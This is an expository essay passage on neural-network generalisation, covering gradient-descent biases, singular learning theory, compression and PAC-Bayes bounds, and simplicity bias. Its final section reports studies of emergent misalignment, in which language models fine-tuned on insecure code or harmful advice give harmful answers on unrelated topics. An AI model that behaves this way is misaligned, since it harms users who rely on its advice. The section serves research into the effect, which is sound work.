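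SGD's lead over random sampling averages 23 percentage points with 30 images, 10 with 300 and 8 with 600. From 30 to 300 images, the lead of gradient-based training shrinks in all twelve comparisons (two datasets, three models and two training methods). From 300 to 600, it shrinks in eight and grows in four, though the increases are small compared with the variation between training runs.

With only three images per class, many very different functions fit the training data, and most of them predict badly. Random sampling gets about 30% of test images right. That is above the 10% expected by chance, so the architecture's bias already helps, but SGD and full-batch gradient descent get between 46% and 61%. More examples rule out most of the bad functions, and the test accuracies of the remaining networks cluster more closely around the most common value. A preference added by training therefore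 matters most when there are few examples. The near-match that Mingard and colleagues found with 10,000 images fits this pattern.

The pattern partly depends on how we measure gradient descent's lead, because differences in accuracy tend to shrink as both methods approach 100%. If we compare errors instead, the randomly sampled base model makes 1.7 times as many as the one trained by full-batch gradient descent on MNIST with 30 images. With 600 images it makes 2.2 times as many, so by this measure the advantage of gradient descent grows. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4.

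The size of the training set probably isn't the whole explanation either. Yang and colleagues generally found that high-volume solutions did better than SGD's, but Pakman and colleagues found that random sampling still did 7 to 12 points worse than SGD with 600 images. The number of weights may also matter, since Yang and colleagues found a larger advantage for sampling in narrower networks, and Peleg and Hein found that SGD benefited from width. Pakman and colleagues acknowledge that their binary networks differ from typical ones.

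Pakman and colleagues also argue that the volume hypothesis isn't a basic explanation, because whether a function generalises well depends on the target. The networks that fit a given training set occupy the same volumes however the test images are labelled. In their view, the large volume of good solutions is therefore a consequence of simplicity bias on tasks where simple functions are the right ones.

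### Biases that training can add

Gradient descent on a linear classifier favours a large margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. Suppose the points at 1 and 2 on a line belong to one class and those at 5 and 6 to another. Any boundary between 2 and 5 fits, and a random search such as guess and check could return any of them. Gradient descent moves towards 3.5, where the margin is largest. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that it maximises the margin for any data that a linear boundary can separate. The theorem doesn't cover deep networks in general, but Peleg and Hein found that margins grew with network width under SGD and only slightly under guess and check.

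Another bias comes from the order in which gradient descent learns. In a model whose output is a weighted sum of fixed patterns, suitably chosen, each step of gradient descent on the squared error removes a constant share of the error in each pattern. After t steps the remaining share is

(1 − ηs)^t,

where η is the step size and s measures how strongly the model's output along that pattern responds to changes in the weights. Suppose that η = 0.5, and that s is 1 for a smooth pattern and 0.01 for a rapidly oscillating one. After ten steps, 0.1% of the error in the smooth pattern remains, compared with 95% of the error in the oscillating one. The oscillating pattern needs about 1,000 steps to get below 1%.

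Very wide networks behave approximately like such a model, and experiments have found that ordinary networks learn in a similar order. In 2019 Rahaman and colleagues reported that ReLU networks fitting a mixture of waves learned the low frequencies first. In the same year, Kalimeris and colleagues found that a linear classifier could account for most of what networks had learned early in training, and that the networks retained this as they learned more complicated structure. Pakman and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which networks learned simple patterns before they memorised noise.

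The order in which a model learns functions affects which one it ends up with, because the gradient vanishes once the examples fit. In the 19-number example, a model that learned straight lines fastest would reach f(x) = x and have no error left to push it towards the cubic. If the examples required a cubic, training would continue until the model had learned one. This resembles Wilson's soft penalty on high powers, except that the penalty is implicit.

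However, how fast gradient descent learns each pattern also depends on the architecture, because the value of s for a pattern depends on how the weights affect the output. A network built to respond most strongly to rapid oscillations would learn those first. It is therefore hard to attribute the bias wholly to either the architecture or gradient descent, even though guess and check can measure how much better SGD does than random sampling.

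SGD may also favour flat solutions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. According to the University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions*, instabilities during training push gradient descent towards these solutions. Flat solutions usually take up more volume in weight space, so this bias may favour many of the same functions that random sampling does.

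### How much volume surrounds a solution

Singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, gives a way to calculate such volumes. It considers all the weight settings near a solution whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, their volume is proportional to

ε^λ,

sometimes multiplied by a power of log(1/ε). The number λ is the learning coefficient. Since ε is below 1, a smaller λ means more volume.

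A network with two weights can illustrate this. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are each +1 or −1, and its output is a(x₁ + bx₂), where a and b are the weights. Consider two targets. One always gives 0, and the other copies x₁. The squared error, averaged over the four possible inputs, is

- a² + a²b² for the target "always 0"
- (a − 1)² + a²b² for the target "copy x₁".

The network outputs 0 everywhere when a = 0, whatever the value of b. It copies x₁ only when a = 1 and b = 0. The settings with a loss below ε therefore form a thin strip in the first case and a small disc in the second. The strip's width, and therefore its area, is proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2. The disc's area is close to πε, so λ = 1. The table gives the areas when b is between −1 and 1.

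| Allowed loss ε | Area for "always 0" | Area for "copy x₁" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.031 | 11 |
| 0.0001 | 0.035 | 0.00031 | 112 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0035 | 0.0000031 | 1,122 |

In this network, 2λ is the number of weights that the function has to fix, which is one for "always 0" and two for "copy x₁". In larger networks, 2λ is similarly an effective number of weights, though it need not be a whole number. If many weights are redundant, 2λ can be far below the actual number of weights. The essay *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* argues on this basis that networks with more weights than examples aren't really overparameterised.

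The essay also disputes that generalisation depends only on broad, flat basins. Flatness is usually measured by the curvature of the loss at the solution, which can miss differences in volume. For example, the losses a² and a² + b⁴ have the same curvature at zero, but b is completely free in the first and only loosely constrained in the second, so λ is 1/2 and 3/4 respectively.

The theory also describes how a Bayesian learner trades fit against volume. After n noisy examples, the learner favours the solution with the lowest value of

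nL + λ ln n,

where L is its average loss, if we ignore smaller terms. Suppose a solution with λ = 1 has an average loss 0.005 lower than one with λ = 1/2. With 100 examples, its better fit is worth 0.5, but its larger λ costs an extra 2.3, so the learner prefers the simpler solution. With 1,000 examples, the better fit is worth 5 and the larger λ costs only about 3.5 extra, so the preference reverses.

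These formulas describe random sampling when there are many examples or the allowed loss is very small, and SGD doesn't have to follow them. With 16 images, Peleg and Hein's networks trained with SGD were 13 percentage points more accurate than randomly sampled ones, a difference that volume alone can't explain.

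## Why should a preference for simple functions lead to correct predictions?

A preference for simple functions helps only if the functions worth learning are simple, which is the second premise of the Occam argument. Researchers have tested this premise by compressing real datasets. A theorem limits the error of any hypothesis with a short description, but people disagree about how much the theorem explains.

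### Compressing labels with a trained classifier

A classifier gives a probability to each possible label. Suppose two people have the images in a dataset and the same trained classifier, but only one of them has the labels. That person can send the labels to the other with a standard method called arithmetic coding, which uses about −log₂ p bits for a label to which the classifier gave probability p. A label with a probability of 0.9 takes 0.15 bits, and one with a probability of 0.01 takes 6.6 bits. The total is the classifier's log loss on the dataset, so training that lowers the loss also shortens the message.

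If the receiver has no copy of the classifier, the sender must describe that too. For inputs X, labels Y and a classifier p, Goldblum and colleagues derive the limit

K(Y|X) ≤ total log loss in bits + K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + c,

where c is a small constant that depends on the programming language.

Listing the 50,000 training labels of CIFAR10 takes 50,000 × log₂ 10, or about 166,000 bits. Suppose, using invented figures, that a classifier typically gives the right label a probability of 0.9, its compressed weights take 60,000 bits, and the program that unpacks and runs it takes 20,000. Encoding the labels with the classifier's probabilities then takes 7,600 bits, so the weights, program and labels together take about 88,000. Very few strings compress this much, so fewer than one in 2^78,000 sets of random labels would have such a short description.

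Goldblum and colleagues did this with fully connected networks trained on tables of data from the website OpenML, and with convolutional networks trained on CIFAR10 and on CIFAR100, a similar set with 100 classes. On most of the tables and on both image sets, the full message was much shorter than a plain list of the labels. They could therefore reject, with extremely high confidence, the idea that the labels came from a uniform distribution over all labellings.

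This result is limited because labels can be far from random without being simple. In the invented example, the message still takes 88,000 bits. The method also gives only an upper limit on complexity, and it detects only regularities that networks can learn. It would probably fail to distinguish parity labels from random ones, although a very short program produces them.

### Labels that no short classifier can fit

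Goldblum and colleagues also prove a no-free-lunch theorem using Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose someone draws m labels uniformly at random from C classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p has an average log loss on these labels of at least

log₂ C − (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + c) / m bits.

The proof follows from the compression limit. A short classifier with a low loss would compress the labels, and hardly any random labels compress.

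With ten classes, 50,000 labels and δ = 0.01, a classifier of 10,000 bits has an average loss of at least 3.12 bits if we ignore c. Guessing has an average loss of 3.32 bits. The classifier therefore gives the right label a typical probability of at most 11.5%, compared with 10% for guessing. With only 1,000 labels, the formula gives a negative number, which places no limit on the loss. A plain list of 1,000 labels takes about 3,300 bits, so a 10,000-bit classifier can store all of them.

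Wolpert's theorem is about inputs outside the training set, whereas this one is about the training labels. A large enough network can still fit random labels, as the Inception network did, but its weights must then contain as much information as the labels. Because real labels can be compressed, Goldblum and colleagues take this result as support for their view that no-free-lunch theorems matter little in practice.

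### A guarantee for short hypotheses

Compressibility matters for prediction because of a result called the finite-hypothesis bound. Suppose we choose one hypothesis before seeing any data and then draw m independent examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the probability that its true error exceeds its training error by t or more is at most

e^(−2mt²).

With 100 examples, the probability of a gap of 0.2 or more is at most e^(−8), or about 0.03%.

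A learner chooses its hypothesis after seeing the data, however, and among many candidates one may fit by luck. To allow for this, we share a total failure probability δ among all the hypotheses. Each hypothesis h gets a share δP(h), where P is a prior that we fixed before seeing the data. Setting e^(−2mt²) equal to δP(h) and solving for t gives

t = √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

The shares add up to at most δ because the prior adds up to at most one. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the limit holds for every hypothesis at once, including the one the learner chooses. If we use the prior P(h) = 2^(−K(h)), the bound becomes

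true error ≤ training error + √((K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

The table shows the largest gap between training error and true error when δ = 0.01, which corresponds to 99% confidence.

| Length of the hypothesis | 100 examples | 60,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 0.30 | 0.012 |
| 10,000 bits | 5.9 (no guarantee) | 0.24 |

An error rate can't exceed 1, so a bound of 5.9 on the gap guarantees nothing. The 10,000-bit hypothesis needs many more examples because there are far more hypotheses of that length, and some will fit a small sample by chance.

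Unlike the capacity of the architecture, this bound distinguishes between true and random labels. A classifier that fits 50,000 random labels from ten classes almost certainly has a description of at least about 166,000 bits, since a shorter one would compress the labels. The bound then limits the gap to about 1.07, which guarantees nothing because the gap can't exceed 1. A classifier that fits the true labels may have a much shorter description, and the bound is then informative even though the architecture is the same.

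A network's weights are far too long to serve as this description. With 50,000 examples, the gap falls below 1 only if the description is shorter than about 144,000 bits. The small Inception network has 1,649,402 weights, so its description could use only about one bit for every eleven weights. Researchers therefore compress a trained network heavily, and the guarantee applies to the compressed version.

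### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds extend this result to learners that draw their hypothesis at random. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) The learner has a prior π before seeing the data and draws its hypothesis from another distribution, ρ, afterwards. Ebtekar and colleagues give a standard version by Olivier Catoni. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average gap is at most

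λ / 8m + (D(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)) / λ.

Here λ is a positive number chosen in advance, and D(ρ‖π), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far ρ has moved from the prior. With the best choice of λ, the limit equals

√((D(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

This is the earlier formula with D(ρ‖π) in place of ln(1/P(h)), and the two are equal if the learner always picks the same hypothesis.

Guess and check draws random networks and keeps those that fit every training example. For this method, D(ρ‖π) equals ln(1/P(S)), where P(S) is the probability that a random network fits the training set. With 1,000 examples and two classes, coin flips would match all the labels with probability 2^(−1000). If random networks fit no more often than that, the gap could be as large as 0.59, which is worse than guessing. If they fit with probability 2^(−100), the gap is at most 0.19. A high P(S) means that the functions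 the architecture makes likely tend to agree with the labels, so the guarantee is good only when the network's bias suits the task.

In 2022 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues combined PAC-Bayes bounds with heavy compression in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*. Their bounds are non-vacuous, meaning they guarantee better performance than guessing, even for models with many more weights than training examples.

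Goldblum and colleagues applied these bounds to convolutional networks trained on data they weren't designed for. They took tables on subjects such as clicks and airline delays, turned each row into an image in which every pixel stood for one column, and trained the networks on these images. Convolutional networks detect patterns among neighbouring pixels, but here a pixel's position had no meaning. The networks still fitted the correct labels more readily than random ones, and the bounds accounted for most of their accuracy on test data. This is good evidence that part of the networks' bias is useful beyond images, though it doesn't show that convolutional networks are the best choice for tables.

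Lotfi and colleagues have since studied language models in two 2024 papers, *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* and *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*. Ebtekar and colleagues list both among the positive signs that guarantees of this kind can apply to practical networks, but they also list several negative results and consider the question open. The second paper's title refers to counting tokens instead of documents as examples. If documents have 1,000 tokens on average, this multiplies m by 1,000, which would divide the gap by about 32. But tokens in the same document depend on each other, so the simple proof above, which assumes independent examples, doesn't cover this case.

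### Wilson's case for a soft preference

Wilson argues that results like these leave little for a new theory to explain. In his view, a learner can fit its training data perfectly and still generalise if it has a flexible set of hypotheses, a loss that is low only when the fit is good, and a soft preference for simple solutions. His example is the polynomial described earlier, with a penalty of γʲwⱼ² on the coefficient wⱼ of each power xʲ.

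The learner minimises the squared error plus the penalty multiplied by a chosen strength. Suppose γ = 2 and the data are the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The line y = x fits them exactly and has a penalty of 2. The cubic y = x³ − 3x² + 3x also fits them exactly but has a penalty of 62, so the learner prefers the line. Now we add a fourth point, (3, 9), which lies on the cubic. The table compares the best-fitting line and quadratic with this cubic.

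| Polynomial | Squared error | Penalty | Total at strength 0.1 | Total at strength 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line: 2.8x − 1.2 | 10.8 | 17.1 | 12.5 | 11.0 |
| Quadratic: 1.5x² − 1.7x + 0.3 | 1.8 | 14.9 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Cubic: x³ − 3x² + 3x | 0 | 62 | 6.2 | 0.6 |

At a strength of 0.1, the quadratic has the lowest total of the three, although it misses every point slightly. At 0.01, the cubic has the lowest total and fits every point. Sterkenburg and colleagues use "regularisation" only for cases like the quadratic, where the learner accepts a worse fit to get a simpler function. In networks that fit every training example, the preference only affects which of the perfect fits the network learns.

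Wilson's view could also explain why larger models often generalise better. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe experiments from 2019 in which Mikhail Belkin and colleagues gradually enlarged several kinds of model. Test error first fell and then rose, as the classical theory suggests, but it fell again once the models were large enough to fit the training data exactly. This pattern is called double descent. Belkin's explanation is that a larger class contains every function in the smaller one, so its smoothest perfect fit is at least as smooth and may be smoother. This explains the second fall only if smoother functions also predict better.

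The finite-hypothesis bound works less well when a model fits noisy labels. Suppose there are two classes and a random 10% of the training and test labels are wrong. Describing which labels are wrong takes about 0.47 bits per example, so a function that fits all m training labels has a description of at least about 0.47m bits. The bound then allows a gap of about 0.40 between training and test error, however large m is. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, no valid bound could go below 0.10, because the training error is zero and even the best possible classifier is wrong on 10% of new labels.

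A 2021 analysis by Peter Bartlett and colleagues suggests how a function that fits noise in its training data can still predict well. In some linear models and simplified networks, the learned function is the sum of a simple part, which makes the predictions, and a spiky part, which fits the noise. If the spikes are narrow enough, new inputs rarely land on them. The finite-hypothesis bound can then be applied to the simple part, which has a short description and a training error of about 10%. Showing that the spikes are harmless requires a separate argument.

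### Does simplicity do the work?

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that accounts like Wilson's change the meaning of "simplicity". The classical theorems are about the capacity of a class of functions, which doesn't depend on whether its members are simple. For example, the curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α. If we label each input by the sign of the curve, we can choose any number of inputs so that every possible labelling of them has a value of α that produces it. The class therefore has unlimited capacity, even though each curve looks simple.

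A class of complicated functions can also have a low capacity, as Ebtekar and colleagues prove. They start with any class of yes-or-no classifiers, toss one coin for each possible input, and reverse every classifier's answer wherever the coin lands heads. The new classifiers look patternless, but the class can still label the same sets of inputs in every possible way, so its VC dimension and the guarantees that depend on it are unchanged. PAC-Bayes bounds behave the same way, because transforming the prior and the learner's final distribution together leaves D(ρ‖π) unchanged.

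The finite-hypothesis bound limits the error of a single hypothesis by the length of its description. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that such bounds depend on a prior, and are tight only if hypotheses that fit the data have short descriptions under that prior. Lotfi and colleagues justify expecting short descriptions by citing the "tremendous amount of structure" in real datasets, which is an assumption about the world.

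We can test this reply with the two languages from the earlier example. In language A the line took 20 bits and the cubic 60, and in language B the line took 21 bits and the cubic 1. The table gives the largest gap for 100 independent examples at 99% confidence.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Cubic | 0.48 | 0.16 |

Both columns are valid if we choose the language before seeing the examples. Language B gives the cubic the better guarantee, although most people would call the line simpler. The guarantee holds because only a few hypotheses can have short descriptions and we fixed these descriptions in advance. It would hold equally well if we had assigned the short descriptions at random, so it doesn't depend on anything intrinsic to the function.

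But the bound holds whether or not the world is simple. Suppose the target is the line and we use language B. The cubic will make many errors on the training examples, so its small gap won't mislead us. If a short hypothesis fits a large training set, the bound supports it whatever the reason for the fit. The objection therefore seems right about the word "simplicity", but too strong if it means that no theorem connects the description of a single hypothesis to its error. The bound doesn't guarantee that any hypothesis on our list will fit. We still need the second premise to explain why short descriptions in ordinary programming languages fit real labels so often.

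Sterkenburg makes a related criticism of appeals to Solomonoff induction. Its prior seems to favour simplicity because we choose programs by tossing a fair coin, so every extra bit halves a program's probability. However, the same family of universal priors, with the same guarantees, also arises from a biased coin, which does not always make shorter programs more probable. If the coin lands on 1 nine times in ten, for example, a program of twenty ones has a probability of about 12%, while a program of three zeros has a probability of 0.1%.

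He applies this to the finding by Mingard and colleagues that the prior of a ReLU network roughly follows Lempel-Ziv complexity. He calls the finding interesting and possibly significant, but doubts that it helps to treat this prior as a stand-in for Solomonoff's. He thinks researchers should ask which kinds of data suit this bias and which do not. The finite-hypothesis bound supports his point, because its derivation works for any prior, not only 2^(−K).

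### Why might real targets be simple?

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to defend the second premise. The most direct is to say that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen proposes that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature, and that we should accept this as a basic principle because it explains how induction can work. Sterkenburg and colleagues find this too general to explain much. The success of machine learning may be evidence that the world is simple, but then we are inferring simplicity from the success it was supposed to explain.

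Another possibility is that people make the data simple when they decide what to measure, which categories to use and which records to include in a dataset. This could help explain the compression results too, since people tend to build labelled datasets around questions they expect to have learnable answers. This explanation applies less well to text from the internet, most of which people wrote for other purposes.

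A more modest approach is to explain the success of networks one domain at a time. In a 2025 paper on image classification, Robert Batterman and James Woodward argue that natural images have specific statistical patterns, including correlations among many pixels, and that deep networks are good at exploiting them. An explanation of this kind is easier to test than a claim about the whole world. But it doesn't offer one principle for all domains, and it leaves open whether "simplicity" is the right word for the patterns. The results with tables suggest that different domains do share some useful structure.

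### Accessibility instead of simplicity

Ebtekar and colleagues agree with Goldblum and colleagues that real data have low complexity, but ask what that complexity is relative to. They also argue that past success can't settle the matter, because the no-free-lunch theorem also applies to series of tasks. They propose favouring predictors that are "accessible", meaning that a short program can produce them from the information the learner already has (the learner's "vantage point").

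For an AI program with access to a computer's command line, the vantage point includes the computer's files, its software and whatever it can download. A language model with billions of weights is accessible if a short command can download it. Next year's stock prices are not accessible, because no short command retrieves them. Data can also be inaccessible when it sits in a collection the program can reach, if specifying which item to retrieve takes a long command. Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary Library of Babel contains every possible book of 410 pages, so directions to a particular book would be about as long as the book itself.

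Their main theorem compares Solomonoff induction from this vantage point with any rival predictor. It states that, on any sequence of data,

extra loss compared with the rival ≤ information that the rival's program holds about the data + a constant.

The information is how many bits shorter the description of the data would be if someone who already has everything in the vantage point also had the rival's program. The constant depends only on the reference computer.

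Suppose the data are 1,000 coin flips. A rival predictor whose program contains a copy of the flips loses nothing, while the universal predictor loses about 1,000 bits. The theorem allows this gap because the rival's program contains 1,000 bits of information about the data. If the rival's program instead contained a million random bits unrelated to the data, a bound based on program length would allow it a lead of a million bits, but the new theorem would allow almost no lead.

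The proof starts with the case where the universal predictor has the rival's program. It can then run that program as one of its hypotheses, so it does at least as well as the rival, up to a constant. Without the program, its loss is higher, and the difference is by definition the information that the program contains about the data.

Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that nobody can reliably create this information from nothing. If a short program generates rivals, even using random numbers, the rivals contain on average no more information about the data than the program's length plus a constant. A rival may contain the right answers by luck, but we can't identify it beforehand. To apply this result to human designers, Ebtekar and colleagues assume that all physical processes are computable, so that an engineer's work also counts as the output of a program.

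The theorem doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a second bound for data that come from a computable process: the extra loss compared with any rival is at most roughly the complexity of that process relative to the vantage point. But nothing ensures that this complexity is low. They argue that no available method would do much better, rather than claiming that the world is simple. Sterkenburg compares an earlier idea of this kind to Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, which was that induction succeeds if any method can.

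The result also holds only for log loss, which rewards a predictor for expressing uncertainty. If we count wrong guesses instead, Putnam's construction gives a sequence on which the universal predictor guesses every bit wrong. On that sequence, either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time, although both programs are short and contain almost no information about the data. Ebtekar and colleagues think such sequences are unlikely to occur naturally, but they haven't yet proved a bound for other scoring rules.

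No computer can run the universal predictor, so the method the theorem supports is also unavailable, and Sterkenburg's objection to computable approximations still applies. Ebtekar and colleagues suspect that modern networks roughly approximate the predictor, but say it remains to be seen whether the networks' bias extends to all short programs.

In the example with 19 numbers, accessibility does give a reason to prefer the line. We could easily write a predictor that settles on f(x) = x after seeing only f(4) = 4, whereas we had no way to single out the cubic until we had seen all three examples, because its formula uses the numbers 4, 8 and 11. If the cubic were the target, a learner that guessed f(0) = 0 would be wrong, but without further information about the target, anyone would need luck to guess correctly.

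## When does a preference for simple functions give the wrong generalisation?

Several sensible rules often fit the same training examples, and the simplest may not be the one people want a network to learn. Suppose a network is trained to tell water birds from land birds using photographs in which every water bird is on water and every land bird is on land. The background then predicts the label as well as the bird's shape does. The network can tell water from grass mostly by colour, but to recognise the shape it has to find beaks and feet in many poses. A network that prefers simple functions will therefore use the background. It will make no errors on new photographs from the same collection, but it will classify a duck on a lawn as a land bird.

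The background here is a shortcut feature, meaning that it is easy to detect and predicts the label in training but not elsewhere. The guarantees for short hypotheses don't rule out this failure, because they assume that new examples come from the same source as the training set. The background rule does have a low error on examples from that source.

### Networks that ignore a perfect predictor

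Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which they knew how simple each feature was. Each example had 50 features and a positive or negative label. The first feature was linear. It lay between 0.1 and 1 for positive examples and between −1 and −0.1 for negative ones, so a single threshold separated the classes. The other 49 were "5-slab" features, whose values fell into five bands that alternated between positive and negative, so separating the classes with one of them took four thresholds. Every feature predicted the label perfectly on its own.

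After training networks on this data, the researchers shuffled the values of some features among the test examples, which broke those features' connection with the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all 49 others changed no predictions and barely changed the output scores. A network trained on data with one linear feature and 249 complex ones behaved the same way. Networks were able to learn the slabs, reaching 100% accuracy when trained without the linear feature.

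In another test, the linear feature took a random value near zero in 10% of examples, which limited its accuracy to 95%. The other 49 features now had seven bands each and were still perfect predictors. The networks scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new examples, but about 50% when the researchers shuffled the linear feature, so the networks had relied on it and ignored the other 49. This is worse than the bird example, because the networks made avoidable errors even on data from the same source as the training data.

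Image networks can also ignore a complex feature when a simpler one predicts the label. In one experiment, each image had a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could reach 95.4% accuracy from the vehicles alone. Relying on one feature also made the networks fragile. The same small change, applied to many images, could flip their predicted labels, and 99.3% of that change fell on the digit. Neither combining several networks nor training on deliberately altered examples made them use the complex features.

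These results are clear partly because the researchers designed the features themselves, and real photographs don't divide so neatly into features. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier studies relied on partly artificial data because there was no general, rigorous definition of a feature.

### How many exceptions pay for a better rule?

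*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses compression to explain which features a neural network learns. We can describe the labels in a dataset by stating a rule and then correcting its mistakes. A simple rule has a short description but may need many corrections.

Suppose the background rule for birds takes 20 bits to describe and the shape rule takes 110 (these figures are invented). The shape rule makes no mistakes, but the background rule fails on one photograph in 100, and we have to list these exceptions. Identifying one photograph among N takes about log₂ N bits.

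| Photographs | Exceptions | Background rule plus exceptions | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 27 bits | 110 bits |
| 1,000 | 10 | 120 bits | 110 bits |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,349 bits | 110 bits |

With 1,000 photographs, it takes about 10 bits to specify each exception to the background rule. The shape rule takes 90 bits more to describe than the background rule, so it gives a shorter total description only when there are more than nine exceptions. If there are no exceptions, the background rule gives the shorter description however many photographs we collect.

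Marty and colleagues apply this to classifiers that give probabilities, as in the earlier compression of CIFAR10 labels. The expected length of the description is

L(p) + N × (average log loss of p per label),

where L(p) is the length of the classifier p in bits. Only the second term grows with N, the number of examples, so, as in singular learning theory, a learner that minimises the total moves from simple rules to more accurate ones as data accumulate.

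To test this, the researchers trained small fully connected networks to say whether a handwritten digit was 5 or more. In one experiment, the digit's shape always gave the right answer, while its colour matched the label in 75% of images. Encoding the labels using colour alone takes about 0.81 bits per label. The networks relied on colour when trained on little data and switched to shape when trained on more. They needed less data to switch when colour was less reliable.

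Another experiment showed that more data can also make a network less robust. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so a network that used only shape could be right at most 85% of the time. They coloured each digit according to its label after flipping, but reversed the meaning of the colours in half of the images, so colour alone was useless. A pattern of pixels at the edge of each image showed which meaning applied. Each half had 50 patterns, so a network that memorised all 100 could predict every label from pattern and colour. Simplicity bias kept the networks relying mainly on shape when they had a moderate amount of data, but with more data they switched to the patterns. What they learned from the patterns would be useless on images from a new source with different patterns.

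Across all their settings, the predicted and actual switching points correlated at 0.976. To estimate L(p), the researchers trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative, and added up the extra loss before each network had learned it. This is a form of prequential code length. By this measure, a feature is simple if the network learns it from few examples. The agreement shows that how fast networks learn each feature separately predicts which one they choose. It doesn't show why networks learn some features faster, or that those features have shorter programs. The account also predicts sudden switches, but the real networks changed gradually.

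### Tasks that suit a different bias

A bias towards simplicity can also hurt when the target is complex, as the earlier task with sums and remainders showed. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for such tasks by replacing ReLU, the activation function that earlier experiments with random weights had linked to the bias. They represented the new activation function as about 50 points joined by straight lines, so it could take almost any shape. An inner loop trained a network with the activation function fixed. An outer loop then moved the points to reduce the network's error on held-out data, using new starting weights and a new split of the data each time.

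On four image datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR10, the learned activation functions were hardly better than ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it arrived at a curve very similar to GeLU, a smooth variant of ReLU that engineers already use. But when networks had to output the class as a number instead of choosing one of ten classes, ReLU networks did worse and the learned activation functions clearly helped. The more accurate networks computed more complex functions, meaning that their output rose and fell more along a straight line between two training examples.

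Tables of data often contain abrupt changes. Electricity demand, for example, may drop sharply between Friday and Saturday. Decision trees, which split data at thresholds, usually do better than ordinary networks on such tables. Across 16 datasets, the learned activation functions closed this gap, and networks with a separate function for each column sometimes beat the trees. The best level of complexity varied between datasets, and ReLU did quite well on some.

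Networks also struggle with modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round as on a clock. They often fit the training examples long before they start to generalise, a delay known as grokking. For addition modulo 27, learned activation functions made networks generalise about ten times faster. A single activation function learned for 22 arithmetic tasks gave an average accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 19.9% for ReLU.

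ReLU networks ignored the photograph in images that combined a digit with a CIFAR10 photograph, as they did in the experiments by Shah and colleagues. One learned activation function made networks use the photograph more, and another made them use the digit more. But with enough training, the networks again relied mainly on the simple features.

These experiments show that better biases exist for some tasks, but they don't show how to choose one in advance. The search needed held-out data from each task, and for the combined images the researchers supplied data in which only the feature they wanted the network to use predicted the label. Accuracy also depends on more than complexity. On photographs of house numbers, Teney and colleagues found equally complex networks with different accuracy. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) adds that the role of the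 bias varies even between types of image task.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a small dataset. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered by accident that a language model fine-tuned to write insecure code can start behaving badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that this result surprised the experts surveyed before its publication. They also produced the effect with other narrow datasets, including bad medical advice and risky financial advice.

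At least two rules fit a dataset of bad medical advice: "give harmful answers to medical questions" and "give harmful answers". Only the model's inductive bias can determine which one it learns. The general rule is shorter because it doesn't need a condition about the subject. Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that broad misalignment is easier to induce than narrow misalignment, and this difference in length may explain why.

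An earlier measurement by Soligo and colleagues supports the idea of a shared general solution. They compared average activations, the numbers that a model's units produce, to find a direction that makes the model behave worse when added to the activations and better when removed. Models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets had similar directions, with a cosine similarity mostly above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones.

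*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that this similarity depends on the datasets. In one model, the average similarity was 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made its behaviour worse. The format of the data also mattered. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average.

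They also tested how far the misbehaviour spreads. For each of 822 prompts, they measured how close the original model's activations were to its average activations on the fine-tuning prompts. After fine-tuning, another language model scored the answers for "evilness" from 0 to 100. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts further from the training data produced less evil answers, with an average correlation of −0.73. In the original models, the correlation was only −0.07. The −0.73 correlation probably overstates how well distance predicts the score of a single answer, because the researchers averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. The judging model's scores also agreed only moderately with human ratings.

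The harmful behaviour spreads beyond the training subject but weakens with distance from it, so neither of the two rules describes these models exactly. The distance depends on what the model learned before fine-tuning, which fits the idea that simplicity is relative to what a learner already represents. A rule that uses the concept "harmful advice", for example, is simpler for a model that already has that concept.

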